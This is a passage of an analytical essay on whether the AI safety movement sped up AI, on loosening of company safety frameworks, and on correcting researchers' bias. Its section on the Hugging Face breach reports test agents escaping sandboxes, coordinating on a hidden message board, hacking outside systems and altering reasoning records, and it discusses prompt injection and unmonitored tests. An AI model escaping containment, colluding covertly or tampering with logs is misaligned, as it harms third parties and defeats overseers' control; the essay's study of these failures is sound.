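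A reader showed Ngo that Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of the AI companies, had praised an early OpenAI paper that applied RLHF to summarising text. Ngo said this moved him towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. Yudkowsky had mainly liked that the researchers measured how the method broke down when they pushed it too far.

Some measurements suggest that safety and capabilities research have blurred together. *Safetywashing* found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it tested correlated closely with models' general capabilities, according to a comment by one of its authors. A company could therefore improve those scores just by building a stronger model, and present the result as progress on safety. The correlation doesn't show that work on the benchmarks made models stronger.

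Another defence is that safety advocates had too little power to change what happened. *did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists the struggles over control of OpenAI, including Amodei's departure, the board's failed attempt to remove Altman and the closure of a team working on the alignment of superhuman AI. By its count, the safety side won only when Musk left and when OpenAI gave up its plan to free itself entirely from its nonprofit. The second victory required pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general, so it is doubtful that more criticism from inside would have been enough. But most of these struggles came after safety researchers had helped make OpenAI a leading company, so the defence is weaker for the earlier decisions to build up its models.

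### The closure of the Lightcone offices

Some people acted on these worries years before Ngo's essay. Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. Rent, food and staff cost about $1.4 million a year, and 500 to 600 people used the office. In January 2023 Lightcone's leaders told members that the office would close that March, and they later published their reasons in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023).

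Habryka had justified the office on the assumption that the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve important problems. He had come to doubt this, and the collapse of FTX in a huge fraud in November 2022 made him doubt it much more. He thought the community had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, although he was quite uncertain about the overall effect. Learning about the danger of AGI seemed to have made people more eager to build it. He now thought expanding the community was likely enough to be harmful that he couldn't justify continuing to spend so much money and effort on it.

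Ben Pace gave more practical reasons too, such as the cost of running two sites. He also thought many newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people. One member had told him that it was often impossible to tell newcomers who were interested in the research from those who were working out how to get rewarded, because both groups asked the same questions.

Habryka noted that people worried about AGI had produced a very large share of the progress towards it. This might mean that worrying about AGI makes someone better at building it, or that the community attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and would have done well in AI anyway. He thought the second explanation less likely. He also suspected his own motives, because he disliked how professional the community had become, and people who feel that way often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old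 ways.

The discussion that followed shows how hard it is to judge other people's motives. Habryka guessed that about 70% of the field's money and staff went to making alignment look respectable instead of solving it, while another commenter put the figure at 10–20%. Habryka cited conversations with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, as evidence that most of the work there was meant to persuade colleagues. Shah said he had probably been talking about a single project, and estimated that such work took about 10% of the effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams. Habryka accepted that he might have misunderstood.

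### Debits and credits

The same question came up in a March 2026 online exchange about field-building, which means recruiting and training people to work on a problem. One participant wrote that if the three companies count as results of field-building, then field-building has probably been strongly net negative so far. Others replied that its benefits must then be counted just as broadly as its harms. Without the movement, there might be far less public awareness of catastrophic risk, far less safety research and fewer people ready to advise governments.

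Habryka was among those who gave this reply, three years after closing the offices. He thought it plausible, but not obvious, that field-building had done net harm. He valued the movement's long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, because people now turn to the movement for help in understanding what is happening. He also thought the effects differed greatly between kinds of field-building. He expected harm from programmes that send people to places where they will be rewarded for building stronger AI, and good from those that place people in jobs where they help others understand the situation accurately.

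Another participant argued that future field-building will speed up AI much less than past efforts did. When few people believed in AGI, one convert with money or talent could matter a lot. Now that companies spend enormous sums on AI for commercial reasons, one more recruit adds little to capabilities but may still add noticeably to the much smaller field of safety. This is a good reason to judge new programmes separately from old ones, although it doesn't change the effect the old ones had.

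Counting both the benefits and the harms also doesn't make them equal. A defender of the movement would subtract the AI progress that other companies would have made anyway, so someone who credits the movement with Anthropic's safety research should also subtract the safety research that its staff would have done elsewhere.

### Money, status and judgement

Ngo and several of his readers think incentives explain much of this history. One alignment researcher replied that taking a capabilities job would probably multiply his income by ten. Company shares can add to the difference, and their value would probably fall if governments sharply restricted AI development. An employee might, for example, own $1.6 million of stock.

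The effect could spread beyond the company, because safety nonprofits may hesitate to criticise Anthropic if it or its staff become major donors. One of Ngo's readers expected the money to go to people who already had status or had made an effort to get to know the donors.

If incentives shape judgement, we would expect people to think better of a company after joining it and to criticise it mainly after leaving. Both happen, but they would also happen if people joined companies they admired and left when disappointed. Ngo finds it telling that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier of capabilities. Staff may have stayed silent because of their pay, or because they agreed with the decision.

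The lawsuit experiments avoided this problem by assigning sides at random, but researchers can't assign careers that way. The nearest substitute would be to survey the same people about AI risk before and after they took a job or became rich from their shares. Nobody seems to have published such a survey, so the direct evidence is mostly personal accounts.

Some of those accounts concern what people said more than what they believed. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled that when they started in 2018, the company guided researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss it as alarmism rooted in science fiction. Changing this took months of internal effort, with resistance coming from middle managers worried about the company's reputation, not from senior leadership. The writer added that the training still made it hard to say more.

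Jan Kulveit, who helps run an alignment research group in Prague, says people get almost no credit for restraint. At a retreat in early 2023, his colleagues discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group published nothing about this and turned to theory, which made it hard to keep staff and raise money until its funding grew in 2026. Other researchers were already publishing similar ideas, so the group's silence probably delayed little. Kulveit thinks that most people in this position change their beliefs until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful, rather than knowingly trading safety for money.

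There are also clear exceptions. Christiano left OpenAI to start a small nonprofit working on alignment theory. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected this to cost him his shares. But Kulveit points out that people listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked at OpenAI, and that somebody who had refused to join would have received much less attention.

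Criticism can also earn people status. Habryka says that working for an AI company, especially on capabilities, badly damages someone's reputation in his circle. One reader told Ngo that his attacks on the field had probably won him more respect than his job at OpenAI. Incentives are therefore a reason to check the arguments on both sides, but they can't show which side is right.

### A world without the movement

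Estimating how much the movement sped up AI requires imagining what would have happened without it. Hao thinks large language models of this kind could have come only from OpenAI. She reports that Google's leaders rejected a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and that Meta's leaders weren't interested either. Ngo thinks she underrates the falling cost of computing. For example, if a model costs $10 million to train and that cost halves every year, a cautious company that will spend no more than $1 million can afford it in a little over three years.

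One of Ngo's readers estimated that the movement had sped up AI development by no more than two to four years in total. A critic of Anthropic guessed that OpenAI's existence brought something like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Both figures are far larger than Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own work, but they cover the work of many more people and are only informed guesses.

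Even an exact figure for the speed-up wouldn't settle whether the movement did harm, because the value of extra time depends on how people would have used it. One writer imagines a history in which nobody took AGI seriously and none of the three companies existed. AI research gets less money at first, and language models spread quietly through office work in 2025. Companies then discover that larger models work much better. By 2027 they are secretly spending billions, and AI has mostly caught up with where it would otherwise have been. Almost nobody has studied how to control it, and people recognise the danger when it is probably too late.

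The writer says the story isn't evidence. Its rapid catching up also depends on an invented deal in which the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines licenses its technology to several other companies. Without that deal, chips would be scarcer and the delay might be much longer. But the story identifies a real weakness in arguments that only count lost years. Suppose the movement brought dangerous AI forward by three years. If each of those years would have reduced the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, the movement's other work has to reduce it by more than three points to outweigh the loss. If hardly anyone would have used the time to prepare, and each year would have reduced the risk by only a tenth of a point, anything over 0.3 points would be enough.

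The story also removes both the warnings and the companies, but the movement Ngo criticises could have kept giving the warnings while staying out of the companies. It would then have had the extra years and some of the safety research. One of Ngo's readers thought it would also have been easy to ignore, because senators would have seen its members as complete outsiders and there would have been no warnings from the heads of AI companies to quote.

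## Whether safety standards at AI companies have drifted

People from the AI safety movement helped to build DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three have since published safety frameworks. Anyone can compare versions of a framework to see where the company relaxed its rules. It is harder to tell whether relaxing a rule was normalisation of deviance, as Vaughan described it at NASA, or a sensible response to new evidence.

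### The conditions for drift

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies face four conditions that preceded the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents. One is production pressure from competition among a few companies and between the United States and China. Another is false assurance from success. Each model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter rules for the next one, even if it is more capable.

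Structural secrecy can arise because safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and incentives. Independent oversight is also weak. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and judge the results, much as Boeing's employees did certification work for the FAA. The expertise needed to check the most advanced models develops mainly inside the companies that make them.

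The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The frameworks show that the companies mostly judge their own compliance. For structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues rely largely on former employees such as Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 saying it put products ahead of safety. People who resign know the company well but are probably more critical of it than those who stay. For false assurance, Barkett and colleagues don't identify a decision in which a company lowered a standard because earlier releases had gone well.

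OpenAI has at least sometimes avoided treating its clean record as proof of safety. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it explained that its earlier models had been safe to release because they weren't capable enough to do severe harm, and that stronger models would need safeguards it could rely on.

### A test based on timing

Because the same facts also fit honest learning, Barkett and colleagues propose applying their timing test to the frameworks. Researchers would collect every version, classify each change as stricter or more permissive, and compare the dates of the changes with those of safety discoveries and competitive events. Learning should also make the definitions of dangerous capabilities more precise or stricter, whereas normalisation of deviance should more firmly establish the clauses that let a company respond to its rivals.

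Barkett and colleagues left this work for later. The table is a rough start. It covers twelve changes, most of them from OpenAI's framework and the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A threshold is a level of ability at which a company has to consider stronger safeguards.

| Date | Change | Direction | Reason the company gave | What the reason rests on |
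|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic fully tests a model after six months of improvements instead of three | Looser | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones | Safety experience |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI research | Tighter | Progress could outrun the company's ability to test for dangers | Safety reasoning |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework | Looser | The risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm | A narrower scope |
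| April 2025 | OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Looser | The rival's model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve | Competition |
| April 2025 | OpenAI requires a report on whether safeguards are good enough | Tighter | Its models would soon be capable of severe harm | Safety reasoning |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stops requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser | The main dangers don't depend on such theft | Safety reasoning |
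| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter | Its research and lessons from earlier versions | Safety experience |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause if it can't keep risks acceptable | Looser | Pausing alone could leave less careful companies in front | Competition |
| February 2026 | Anthropic starts publishing regular reports on overall risk | Tighter | The public should see its reasoning about risks and benefits | Transparency |
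| April 2026 | Anthropic lets a trust that helps oversee it request outside reviews | Tighter | None in the list of changes | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic shares complete risk reports with at least 200 staff instead of all regular staff | Looser | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Secrecy |
| August 2026 | OpenAI monitors all training and tests in which its strongest models use tools | Tighter | Its agents had broken into another company's systems | New safety information |

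The equal number of looser and tighter changes means little, because the companies also made many smaller changes. The stated reasons are more informative. Companies cited competition for two of the six loosenings, and those two most directly allow a company to accept more risk.

A company's stated reasons for relaxing a safety standard may leave out the pressure of a deadline. In May 2025, Anthropic made its next security standard easier to meet, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Its argument for the change was plausible, since few employees could steal a model and most of the dangers it had in mind didn't require theft. But the timing resembles NASA's last-minute waiver for the shuttle's backup seals. Outsiders would have had less reason for suspicion if Anthropic had reached the same conclusion months earlier.

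Google DeepMind tightened its safety framework in September 2025. It added the threshold for manipulation and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, so DeepMind wasn't simply loosening its standards to match its rivals.

### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

OpenAI's earlier framework treated dangerous persuasion as one of its main categories of risk. In 2025, OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It reserved the framework for severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a reasonable limit for a document about catastrophes, but Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing models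 for their ability to spread disinformation would become voluntary.

Harmful manipulation later reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about the company's legal obligations. Outside rules can therefore bring a risk back into a company's documents after the company has dropped it from its own framework.

Critics also disliked the clause about rivals, in which OpenAI said "we may adjust our requirements". The full clause is narrower than that phrase suggests. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival.

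Several companies with such a clause could still lower one another's standards. Suppose companies A, B and C have safeguards worth 90, 80 and 60 points. B responds to C by dropping to 61, and A then responds to B by dropping to 62. A and B are each still more protective than the rival they responded to, but C, the least careful company, has in effect set the level for all three. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company would decide for itself whether it had met that condition.

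OpenAI said the revision reflected a year's experience with safety frameworks. It also said it was releasing better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Both experience and production pressure could explain the timing.

A company can also loosen a standard by interpreting it narrowly. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. Safety experts said this level required safeguards against misalignment, in which the model acts against people's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

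The condition about independence appears in the framework's description of the risk. The list of required safeguards beside it includes protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use but doesn't repeat the condition. OpenAI was interpreting its own rule, and its interpretation is possible but lenient.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely.

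Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, describe the revision in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. It also promised to try to match a rival's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. It still commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures that it can't yet match.

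Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Experience with the policy also played a part. AINews reports that Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to tell when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and mentions tension at the time between Anthropic and American defence officials over safeguards. Anthropic, however, gave competition as the main reason.

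Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy, including in response to rivals, but he concedes that people could easily have taken it for a binding commitment. Williams and Freund trace how the exception for rivals grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the second version extended it to any developer about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic built the whole policy around the difference between what it would do alone and what it would do if others did the same.

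This is the clearest match in the frameworks for what Barkett and colleagues predict under normalisation. But it lacks an important part of Vaughan's account, in which NASA's engineers came to believe that damaged seals were acceptable. Anthropic kept the stricter standard as a recommendation and said openly that it might not meet it alone, which looks more like a deliberate trade-off than a danger that people had stopped noticing.

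The timing test can't distinguish these cases, because any response to competition counts as a sign of normalisation. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone would make the world less safe, its response to rivals was justified, but every company can make the same argument about the others.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later became more positive. They had doubted Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

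Anthropic has changed one threshold in its policy several times. Under the old policy, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had made the risk acceptable if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one, which is crossed only if AI dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July 2026. The July version makes clear that the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down by as much.

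Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway progress. This is hard to define, so a clearer definition could be a sign of learning. But the threshold involves a doubling of the pace of progress, which is close to METR's October estimate for Anthropic's improvement on well-defined tasks. Further changes to the threshold therefore deserve more suspicion than the early ones did.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

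Incidents can show whether staff treat warnings as seriously as the written rules suggest. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and mostly apart from one another. In July, some of the agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several earlier warnings.

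In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The leaders who handled a related problem in July didn't know about the message board or realise how significant the communication was.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The people on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

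A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. On 5 July the security team opened an incident. Staff then closed the weakness they knew about, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had made a new board and were back on the internet.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the attack the next day. It announced its involvement on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff first saw an agent reach the internet.

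Structural secrecy describes these events well. One team had seen the behaviour, but the people responsible for a later response lacked the information to recognise it. Before Challenger's launch, senior NASA officials similarly lacked information that others had.

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue comes closest to normalisation of deviance, but whether it counts depends on why staff made it. It would count if they had grown used to similar alerts coming to nothing, but not if they simply misunderstood a new kind of event. OpenAI says its staff had not yet understood the wider implications in early July, which suggests a misunderstanding, but it also says it is still reviewing how its practices shaped the response.

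Outsiders have had limited means of checking this. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to investigate only the events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the observation in May, the decision on 27 June or the response on 5 July. Those three events matter most for judging whether staff had become used to warnings.

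### Tests without safeguards

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but they weren't running on these tests. The company later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's framework calls for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, because refusals can conceal what the model is able to do. This is a good reason to remove some safeguards during testing, but it doesn't require turning off the monitoring.

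Anthropic had made the same omission. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests that lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Alan Chan of GovAI said that AI companies had often not applied safeguards to models used internally, though he didn't tie this to a particular incident. The omission at both companies suggests a shared habit of treating internal tests as safe, but it isn't clear that either had a written rule against running tests unmonitored. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, but had misjudged which work that was.

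External rules had the same weakness. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules might not cover it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it, according to its first public account of the incident (2026). It then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

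A new OpenAI rule also shifts the burden of proof for the most serious alerts. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. Before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had instead been expected to prove that launching was unsafe. In OpenAI's 27 June test, work continued even after staff had traced the alert to real activity. OpenAI also said it was clarifying who must hear about a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

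These changes required sacrifices and followed new safety information, which is what Barkett and colleagues expect from an organisation that is learning. But NASA's reforms after Challenger weakened over time, and OpenAI hasn't yet had years of releases without incident, during which its changes could weaken too.

Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training for a second time. The first fixes were therefore incomplete, but staff did stop the work. In November the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards for each stage from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that models now train without internet access, and that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

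Other evidence is harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Spreading safety work across a company could bring it closer to daily decisions, but it could also leave nobody with the standing to object.

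One of the framework's strictest rules is that if a model reaches the "Critical" level of ability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI decided that a new model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed this in *Path to Astra*. In between, it paused many uses of the model but let some training and testing continue under its new security requirements.

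This complied with the rule only if those requirements were strict enough to count as safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and on 18 August it was still promising to do so. The rule coincided with a real slowdown, but OpenAI was working out what the rule required after the model had arrived.

### Known weaknesses in AI products

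In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies have normalised a danger in products they already sell. He focuses on agents that can act on a user's behalf. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from the user. Rehberger argues that nobody can rely on a language model to ignore such instructions, so other software should check the model's proposed actions before they are carried out.

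He sees many companies skipping this step. They take a temporary shortcut, nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes standard practice. They drop human checks because "it worked last time". Researchers keep demonstrating new attacks, and agents have also caused harm without any attacker, for example by deleting a company's live database.

A clean record is weak evidence that an agent is secure against attacks. If one email in 10,000 contains an attack, an agent that reads 1,000 emails has about a 90% chance of encountering none, however vulnerable it is. The record is even less informative than NASA's record with O-rings was, because attackers can wait until many people have given agents access to their bank accounts.

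Companies mostly respond by acknowledging the problem and warning their customers. daily.dev's summary of the essay says that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledge such vulnerabilities. Rehberger considers it drift to promote agents while warning that they might compromise a user's computer. But customers may also be knowingly accepting a risk in exchange for a useful product. That defence works for experts who limit what an agent can access, but it is much weaker for people who keep the default settings. Rehberger is most critical of products that are insecure by default.

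OpenAI also argues that its public products have protections that its July tests lacked. When it ran a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI designed that measurement after the incident, so it is weak evidence of how well the same protections would stop a different kind of attack.

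Rehberger uses Vaughan's term loosely. He accuses companies of breaking a general principle of computer security, but a company that never adopted that principle hasn't departed from its own standard. His description of how shortcuts become habits could still be right.

Simon Willison (2025) endorsed the argument in his own post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, and wondered whether anyone would care before prompt injection caused serious economic harm. The Hugging Face breach, which made headlines seven months later, involved a related weakness. One agent recognised that attacking the company would be unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

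### Poor security as the alternative explanation

Many cybersecurity specialists have a simpler explanation for the breach, that OpenAI neglected basic precautions. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, largely agree. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the breach, and that additional investment in control would achieve more than the same investment in alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies organise their safety work.

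If they are right, "drift" may be the wrong word for part of what happened, because a company can't drift from a precaution it never took. The remedy would also differ, since a company without monitors on its tests needs to install them, while one whose staff see a warning and carry on needs to find out why. OpenAI had both problems. Its best monitors were off, and the evaluation continued after another tool raised an alert on 27 June.

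Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They take some comfort that the agents' behaviour became public while agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. Future warnings may be harder to notice. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan said that the AI tools investigators used to review those records were "super, super unreliable".

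## Whether to correct for the bias, and by how much

Unlike a company with a safety framework, a researcher who suspects that they overrate their own work has no written standard to check it against. They can lower their estimates of its benefits to correct for this, but people in AI safety disagree about whether to do so and by how much.

### When a discount changes the decision

Suppose a researcher overstates a project's benefit by a factor of b and understates its harm by a factor of h. The true benefit is the estimated benefit divided by b, and the true harm is the estimated harm multiplied by h. The project therefore does more harm than good when:

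estimated benefit / estimated harm < b × h

For example, suppose the researcher estimates a benefit of 10 units and a harm of 2, with b = 2 and h = 3. The estimated ratio is 5, which is below b × h = 6. The true benefit is 5 and the true harm is 6, so the researcher expects a net gain of 8 units from a project that causes a net loss of 1. The project would still have produced a net gain if the researcher had made only one of the two mistakes, of 3 units if they had only overstated the benefit and 4 if they had only understated the harm.

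Nobody knows b or h for AI safety research. If both are 1.1, a project is worthwhile as long as its estimated ratio is above 1.21. If both are 10, the ratio has to be above 100.

In an invented example, interpretability research at a university has an estimated benefit of 10 and an estimated harm of 1. A safety job at a frontier company, one that builds the most advanced AI models, has an estimated benefit of 30 and an estimated harm of 10. On these estimates, the job is better, with a net benefit of 20 compared with 9 for the research. If the benefits are overestimated by a factor of 2 (b = 2) and the harms underestimated by a factor of 3 (h = 3), the research still does some good (5 − 3 = 2), but the job does net harm (15 − 30 = −15).

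This discount divides both projects' ratios by 6. The research has the higher ratio both before the correction (10 against 3) and after it (1.7 against 0.5). A uniform discount can therefore change whether a project is worth doing, but not how projects rank by their ratios. The ranking by net gain reversed here, though, because the correction multiplies estimated harm and the job had more of it. A funder would need evidence that the bias differs between the projects to learn which ratio is more inflated. A set percentage for everyone, such as some governments add to the estimated costs of public projects, doesn't provide that evidence.

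A discount also can't reveal a harm that the researcher left out, because h times zero is still zero.

Correcting an estimate twice is a mistake too. Suppose the interpretability team has already lowered its benefit to 5 and raised its harm to 3 before applying for money. A funder who mistakes these for uncorrected estimates and applies the same correction gets 2.5 and 9, and rejects a worthwhile project. This can easily happen when a researcher, a manager and a funder each correct for optimism without telling the others. They can avoid it by reporting the original figure alongside the correction.

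### Rough estimates need larger discounts

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky gives a reason for discounting that applies even to people with no bias. He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly trust the second rating more. A beer-ranking website handles this by adding ten imaginary reviews at the average rating, 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. By that method the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

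Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, and it is the same shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommend. A rougher or more extreme estimate needs a larger discount, so Karnofsky objects to simply multiplying a doubtful estimate by 1%, 10% or 20%. Suppose similar actions have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of X with an error as large as X. The adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 shrinks to 0.001. Multiplying the larger claim by 1% would give 10, which is ten thousand times too high.

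Toby Ord replied that he agreed with adjusting estimates but that the normal distribution behind this formula doesn't fit every case. The size of the adjustment also depends heavily on the assumed spread. David Barry, another reader, took an estimate that certain health charities save a life for $100 and assumed it described the top 5% of them. A typical charity of that kind would then need about $4,500 to save a life if cost-effectiveness varied very widely among them, but only $260 if it varied much less.

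Karnofsky's argument counts against the frontier job more than against the research, because the claim that one careful employee will change how a company handles a dangerous model is large and hard to support. But the argument applies equally to extreme estimates of harm. If a critic calculates from several guesses that one interpretability paper will bring dangerous AI forward by a year, that figure should be reduced a lot too.

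Karnofsky usually prefers intuition to an explicit formula, because formulas leave out much of what people know. He admits that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. This is a serious weakness when people judge their own impact, because they have a stake in the answer.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm is a separate reason for caution. Suppose a team has a safety method that is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 8 units of harm, and it will find out which within a year. Publishing now has an expected value of +1. If waiting reduces the possible benefit to 8, then waiting and publishing only if the method turns out to be beneficial has an expected value of +4. But if the team could withdraw the method after a year with only 1 unit of harm done, publishing now would have an expected value of +4.5 and would be better than waiting.

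Nobody can withdraw a published interpretability method, though a typical paper probably doesn't do much damage. An employee who resigns from a frontier company can't take back the improvements they made to its models. Caution therefore matters more when deciding whether to take such a job than when deciding whether to publish. But waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime, and feedback on AI safety work is scarce. Delay can also do irreversible harm, if a catastrophe happens before someone develops a method that would have prevented it.

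### Rules for people who can't trust their own reasoning

In two essays from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people should sometimes refuse to act on their calculations. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* suggests that evolution shaped people to seek power for themselves while sincerely believing they are doing it for the group. Someone's conclusion that they should cheat their way to power for everyone's good is therefore very weak evidence that they should.

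Suppose a person faces 1,000 opportunities to break a moral rule, and breaking it would be for the best in 10 of them. They recognise 9 of those 10, but they also mistakenly see a justification in 99 of the other 990. They will feel justified 108 times and be right in 9 of those cases, or about 8%. Such a person would do better to follow the rule every time, unless the rare exceptions matter enormously.

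A researcher could try to correct for the bias and recalculate, but Yudkowsky argues in *Ethical Injunctions* that the same bias affects the correction. For example, a researcher who wants the frontier job may decide that 1.5 is a reasonable value for both b and h. The job's estimated ratio of 3 then comfortably exceeds their product, 2.25. Yudkowsky also warns against waiting for a tempting case before deciding whether to trust one's own judgement. He notes that people who think they have outgrown a moral rule nearly always want a more lenient one. Someone who revised their rules without bias would sometimes make them stricter, so a researcher could check for bias by looking at whether any of their own revisions did.

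Yudkowsky was writing about acts such as lying, stealing and murder, and neither interpretability research nor taking a lawful job involves any of these. Conjecture extends the argument by comparing deliberately accelerating AI to stealing, which most people accept only in extreme circumstances. By that comparison, taking the frontier job would need an exceptional justification, at least if the job involves improving the models. The comparison will persuade only people who already think speeding up AI is clearly wrong, and even Ngo isn't confident of that.

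### Choosing as if for many people

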